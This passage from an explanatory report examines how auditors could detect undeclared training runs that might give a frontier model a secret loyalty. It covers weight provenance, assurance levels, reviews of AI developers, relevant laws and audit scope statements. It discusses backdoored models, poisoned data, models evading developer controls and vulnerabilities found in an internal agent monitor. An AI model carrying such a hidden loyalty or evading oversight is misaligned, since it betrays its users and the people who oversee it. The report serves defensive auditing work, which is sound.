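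There could be an innocent reason, because converting a file to another format changes its hash even if the model stays the same. The auditor therefore converts the archived copy of Chat to the same format and compares its numbers with those in the unknown file. Suppose they differ too much for conversion to explain. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a way to test from the weights alone whether one model descends from another, and in this example the test indicates that the unknown file descends from Chat. Neither cluster has a job that could have produced the file, and every chip-hour is accounted for. The storage log shows that someone replaced the file between 6 p.m. on 3 June and 9 a.m. the next day, using a service identity that four people control.

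The auditor can conclude that the released model received training that is missing from the developer's records. That training took place either on an undeclared machine or on a declared one with false logs. The auditor would interview the four people first, although an intruder could have used the same identity. The evidence does not prove that the model has a secret loyalty, since an engineer who fixed a bug on a borrowed server would have left the same evidence.

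Even so, the auditor now has copies of the model from before and after the unexplained change. Tests that need a clean model for comparison can use Chat, whose records are intact. The developer can also withdraw the release and repeat the reinforcement learning from Chat, which would remove whatever the unknown run added. Neither step requires finding the 16 chips. If somebody had deleted the unknown file and left only its hash, the developer could still rebuild from Chat, but the auditor would have to look for the change in Reasoner, after reinforcement learning had altered the model further.

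### A different inventory

An auditor who follows the weights needs two lists instead of a list of every chip the developer could reach. One covers every place that holds the weights, including backups, serving clusters, cloud hosts, partners and customers. Each entry should record the hash of the copy, the dates it was there, the identities that could read or replace it, and any route back to the developer.

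The other list covers every input to the official run, including the starting checkpoint, the code and settings, and each data file with its source and change history. It also includes any other model that wrote training examples or scored answers, because someone could tamper with that model to influence the released one. Those models need their own provenance records. The list also includes any adapters or hidden instructions the developer adds after training.

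The declared clusters stay in the inventory because they hold weights and run the official jobs. The second cloud account needs an entry only if a copy of the weights reached it. This approach works only for periods when the developer kept reliable records of copies and releases. If those records began in March and the model's oldest checkpoint dates from the previous October, the auditor still has to search for undeclared machines used in the five months in between.

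## What access can auditors get today, and what does it let them claim?

An auditor can trace a model's weights, or search the months before the weight records began, only as far as the developer gives access to its files. In late 2026, the developer mostly decides how much access to give. A report on a developer's compute therefore has to describe the auditor's access as carefully as the findings.

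### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels cover safety and security in general, but each gives auditors access to different compute records. The dates in the table are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and the costs are rough guesses.

| Level | Compute records the auditor sees | Can the auditor detect an undisclosed run? | Cost | Feasible when? |
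|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Only the company's own statements about how it trains | No | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Records of how the company allocated its compute, and samples of training logs | No | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Full compute accounting and detailed logs, backed by cryptographic records | Major runs, if the accounting is adequate | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
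| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, signed evidence from the chips, unannounced inspections | Yes, even fairly small ones | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither level of audit would reveal a hidden training run. At AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The invented developer's allocation records would leave out the second cloud account, so no sample of those records could include it.

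AAL-3 might not be enough either. The paper's example of an AAL-3 conclusion rules out only undisclosed runs "exceeding the agreed threshold". If the invented developer and its auditor agreed on 10,000 chip-hours, just under 1% of a month's capacity, the threshold would be 125 times the size of the hidden run. An AAL-3 auditor would have a better chance of detecting the run from the cryptographic records, which could show a break in the history of the weights.

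AAL-4 auditors should catch small hidden runs, though Brundage and colleagues don't say how small. Several of the methods they list, such as signed evidence from hardware and testing sample chips for tampering, work on machines the auditor already knows about. Bounties for staff who report unaccounted-for compute are the clearest exception.

### Portfolio blindness

Brundage and colleagues use "portfolio blindness" to mean examining a company's most visible or best-behaved system and applying the result to the whole company. A frontier developer has many models at once, including old checkpoints, internal research models, previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for one customer, and copies of the weights in customers' data centres. An audit of the flagship product can be accurate and still miss a riskier model elsewhere.

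A secret loyalty could be in just one version of a model. If a developer made a special version for a government agency, a principal might target only that version. An auditor who perfectly reconstructed the public version's training would have no evidence about the agency's version.

An auditor can make the same mistake with machines. Suppose the auditor checks every training job on Cluster A, which accounts for 610,000 of the 780,000 training chip-hours declared for the month, or 78%. The auditor would still miss the reinforcement learning, which the developer did on Cluster B. The percentage also depends on a total that the developer supplied, and that total leaves out the second cloud account.

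Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including how much computing hardware it has and how it divides that hardware among projects. They add that a company unable to account for its own compute may not understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor. An auditor should report the gap without waiting to find out which explanation is right.

### What reviewers have seen

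The deepest published look inside a developer so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier AI models. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

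Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal figures for headcount, training compute, benchmark scores and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

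The data did include some compute figures. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which mentions "training compute in each domain" alongside measures of different kinds of training, but not a register of clusters or cloud accounts. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion or verified the allocation.

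METR was not looking for hidden runs, so none of this is a failing in its assessment. But a process auditor would need different records, because total training compute shows how much work a company did but not where it happened or whether the total is complete.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also give them more chips for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. A verified record of research compute would help settle the disagreement.

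Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and METR could say when it had done so. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. The chair of a House of Commons committee then wrote to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

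These redactions limited what readers saw, but METR's own access was also limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it expected but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. A declined request harms an inventory more than a redaction does, because the auditor can't account for a record it never receives.

Access to internal documents still proved useful. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and noted that the true figure might plausibly be higher. An auditor could likewise compare the compute a developer describes in public with the figures its managers use.

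Other reviews have been shallower or have covered other subjects:

- For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, with further evidence in writing and in conversation.
- In a report that METR published in May 2026, it examined the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's account of the terms. The companies let METR test internal models and approved which non-public evidence it could publish, but had no editorial control.
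- METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the live system, which METR has not verified.

All this access was voluntary. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke and its staff are too close to the industry to meet the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and AI companies' employees. In the November assessment, it also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

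However, METR (2026) published its view in May 2026 that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. That counts against the idea that voluntary reviewers merely approve what they are shown. The concern about revocable access remains, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. Such access may not be enough for an inventory, because few employees at a large company can open the purchase ledger, the full tree of cloud accounts and the security team's logs. An auditor should therefore ask for those by name.

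### What the law lets anyone demand

No law in force in late 2026 clearly gives an auditor the right to a full list of a developer's machines. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through technical means, including source code. The technical documentation must state the computing resources used in training. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

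These powers apply to training on rented chips, since the provider has to report the compute no matter who owned the chips. A company that has someone else develop a model for it also counts as the provider under the act, so it can't avoid these powers by outsourcing the work. But the Commission addresses its requests to the provider, and the same articles don't directly require a sister company or a cloud company to answer them. If the Commission asked a developer about its suppliers, it might get only the developer's account.

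California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to describe, when they release a model, how far they involved outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor or show anyone their compute records. Its broad definition of affiliates is used only to count revenue, and it puts no disclosure duty on chip sellers or cloud companies as suppliers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) predicts that California's implementation of the law will matter well beyond the state, but implementation can't easily add an inspection right that the act left out.

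New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that could become a natural recipient for an unredacted audit. The act does not require an inventory of affiliates' machines, rented accounts or suppliers.

Three proposals before the US Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones:

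- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

A government evaluator inside the company could look at rented accounts through the developer's own systems. A regulator could reach affiliates and suppliers only if the final text defined the developer to include companies under common control and let the regulator demand records from third parties. A licensing system could partly avoid this problem by withholding approval until the developer's suppliers had answered the auditor.

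Anthropic has been promoting its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would use independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only over an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A model with a loyalty that the developer's own chief executive had ordered might not count as evading those controls.

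Developers are also under pressure to hire auditors before any bill passes. Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, though a hiring deadline does not itself determine what those auditors may see.

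### How a report can state its boundary

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to include a scope section that lists what the auditor left out and why, for example because the company denied access. METR already does a version of this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which begins by saying that the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review was fairly lightweight. It adds that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

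In financial auditing, a scope limitation is anything that stops the auditor from getting enough evidence. If the missing evidence could matter but concerns only part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If it could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims and gives no opinion. Under American rules, auditors should ordinarily disclaim when the client imposes a significant restriction.

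Brundage and colleagues say that if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, and they cite these accounting standards in support. That seems to go further than the standards do, since an auditor who qualifies or disclaims an opinion reports that evidence is missing without presuming it was bad. In an audit for secret loyalties, a qualification or disclaimer is easier to defend than an adverse inference, because a developer could refuse access either to comply with a supplier's confidentiality clause or to hide wrongdoing.

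A compute auditor can't judge how much a gap matters by its size, since even a tiny run could affect every user. The auditor can instead give separate opinions on correctness and completeness. For example, the auditor might approve the developer's account of how it used its declared machines, but disclaim an opinion on whether its list of machines was complete.

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security. The company often depends on a cloud provider for some of those controls, and the report can cover them in two ways. Under the carve-out method, the report names the service the provider performs and lists what the company assumes the provider does, but the accountant doesn't test the provider's controls. Under the inclusive method, the accountant tests those controls too, and the provider has to make its own formal statement.

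Carve-outs are tempting for an AI audit because large cloud companies have little reason to join every customer's examination. They are reasonable for matters such as the cloud company's fire safety, but unsafe for the list of accounts and for any partner lab that can return weights to the developer, because a hidden run could take place entirely inside the carved-out part. The auditor should include both in the examination and, if the partner won't cooperate, report a scope limitation instead of calling the omission a carve-out.

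Auditors also ask managers for a signed letter saying that they have handed over all the relevant records. At AAL-1, such statements may be the only evidence about training. A compute auditor could ask the chief executive, the finance chief and the head of infrastructure to confirm in writing that the list of entities, machines, accounts and copies of the weights is complete, and the head of each subsidiary to do the same for its part. This might prompt honest executives to ask more questions before signing. It wouldn't stop a dishonest executive from signing, but prosecutors or investors could then use that specific lie. The letter can't replace the other checks, because managers can sincerely vouch for a list that omits an engineer's private account.

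The report should also say what happens if somebody finds more compute later. If American financial auditors learn of facts that existed when they signed their report and might have changed it, they have to investigate. If people are still relying on the report and the client won't correct the record, the auditors have to warn regulators and known readers. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI certifications should downgrade automatically after a material change, but note that nobody has agreed on what counts as material.

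This kind of audit could require the auditor to reopen the report if any machine, account or copy of the weights that existed during the audit period, however small, was missing from the inventory. The contract should require the developer to tell the auditor within days of discovering an omission. Compute that the developer acquires after the period belongs in the next audit, unless somebody used it to alter the model that the report covers.

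### A scope statement for the invented developer

Suppose an auditor has finished work at the invented developer and found nothing suspicious. The scope statement might read:

> This report covers the Developer and its two subsidiaries, and the training of the model that the Developer released on 1 August, from its first checkpoint in October of the previous year until 30 November. We compared the job logs for Cluster A, Cluster B and one cloud account, 1,600 chips in all, with records that we obtained directly from the companies operating the machines. We explained every difference of more than 50 chip-hours. We asked six cloud companies for every account linked to the Developer's legal entities, tax numbers and email domains. Four answered in full, one did not reply, and one, a reseller, refused. One partner lab holds the weights. We have its written statement but did not test its records.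 We did not search employees' personal accounts. The Developer has no reliable log of copies of the weights before 1 March. In our opinion, the Developer used the 1,600 chips as it declared. Because of the gaps above, we give no opinion on whether the inventory is complete. We found no undeclared machine or account. If we learn of one that existed during the period, we will revise or withdraw this report.

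Every sentence in the statement could be true even if the hidden run took place, for example on an account with the reseller that refused. A reader who knew that could decide whether to press the reseller, and a later auditor would know where to start.

The same evidence would not support the claim "We accounted for all the compute behind the model and can confirm that nobody tampered with it." The auditor knew about 1,600 chips, but there may have been others. The reconciliation also didn't test what people did or how the model behaved, so it would miss tampering such as poisoned data in an official run, which would leave the chip-hours unchanged. Even the weaker claim "We found no evidence of undisclosed training" would mislead if the report didn't also mention the refusal and the missing reply.

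### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have serious reasons to resist giving auditors access to compute information. Anthropic says its compute and training information is too commercially sensitive to publish. A rival who knew how a company divided its chips among different kinds of training could learn which methods were working.

Auditors can see such information without publishing it. In company mergers, "clean teams" study a competitor's confidential records in isolated rooms and stay out of decisions where they could misuse what they learned. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, with auditors working on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. The published scope statement needs to reveal few trade secrets; for example, it could leave out the chip counts and still disclose that a supplier refused to answer.

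This protects the developer better than the public, who have to trust the auditor's judgment. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body receive the unredacted report and inspect the audit itself. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and the company's other evidence. Congress could also subpoena a supplier that doesn't have to answer a private auditor.

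Security is a harder objection. A list of every place that holds a model's weights, and of who can read them, would help a thief steal them. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry information between them, even by accident. The auditor can reduce the risk by checking hashes instead of copying the weights, splitting the inventory among team members, and leaving the combined list at the developer's site. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip where an auditor can run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried software for this only on small systems outside live use.

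The cost objection is stronger for smaller developers. If an AAL-3 audit cost $5 million a year, that would be about 0.05% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The invented developer's 1,600 chips would cost about $42 million a year at $3 per chip-hour, so the same audit would add 12% to its compute bill, and a $1 million AAL-2 audit would add more than 2%. A smaller developer could reasonably ask for a cheaper audit with a narrower opinion, or for a regulator to pay for the survey of cloud companies and share the results with all the developers it oversees.

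Delay may worry a large developer more than the fee. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and by one estimate a leading company releases a major model about every 16 weeks. An auditor who started from scratch for each model would either delay its release or report too late to affect it. If the developer kept the inventory current, and the auditor checked new accounts and copies of the weights as they appeared, most of the work would be finished before the release.
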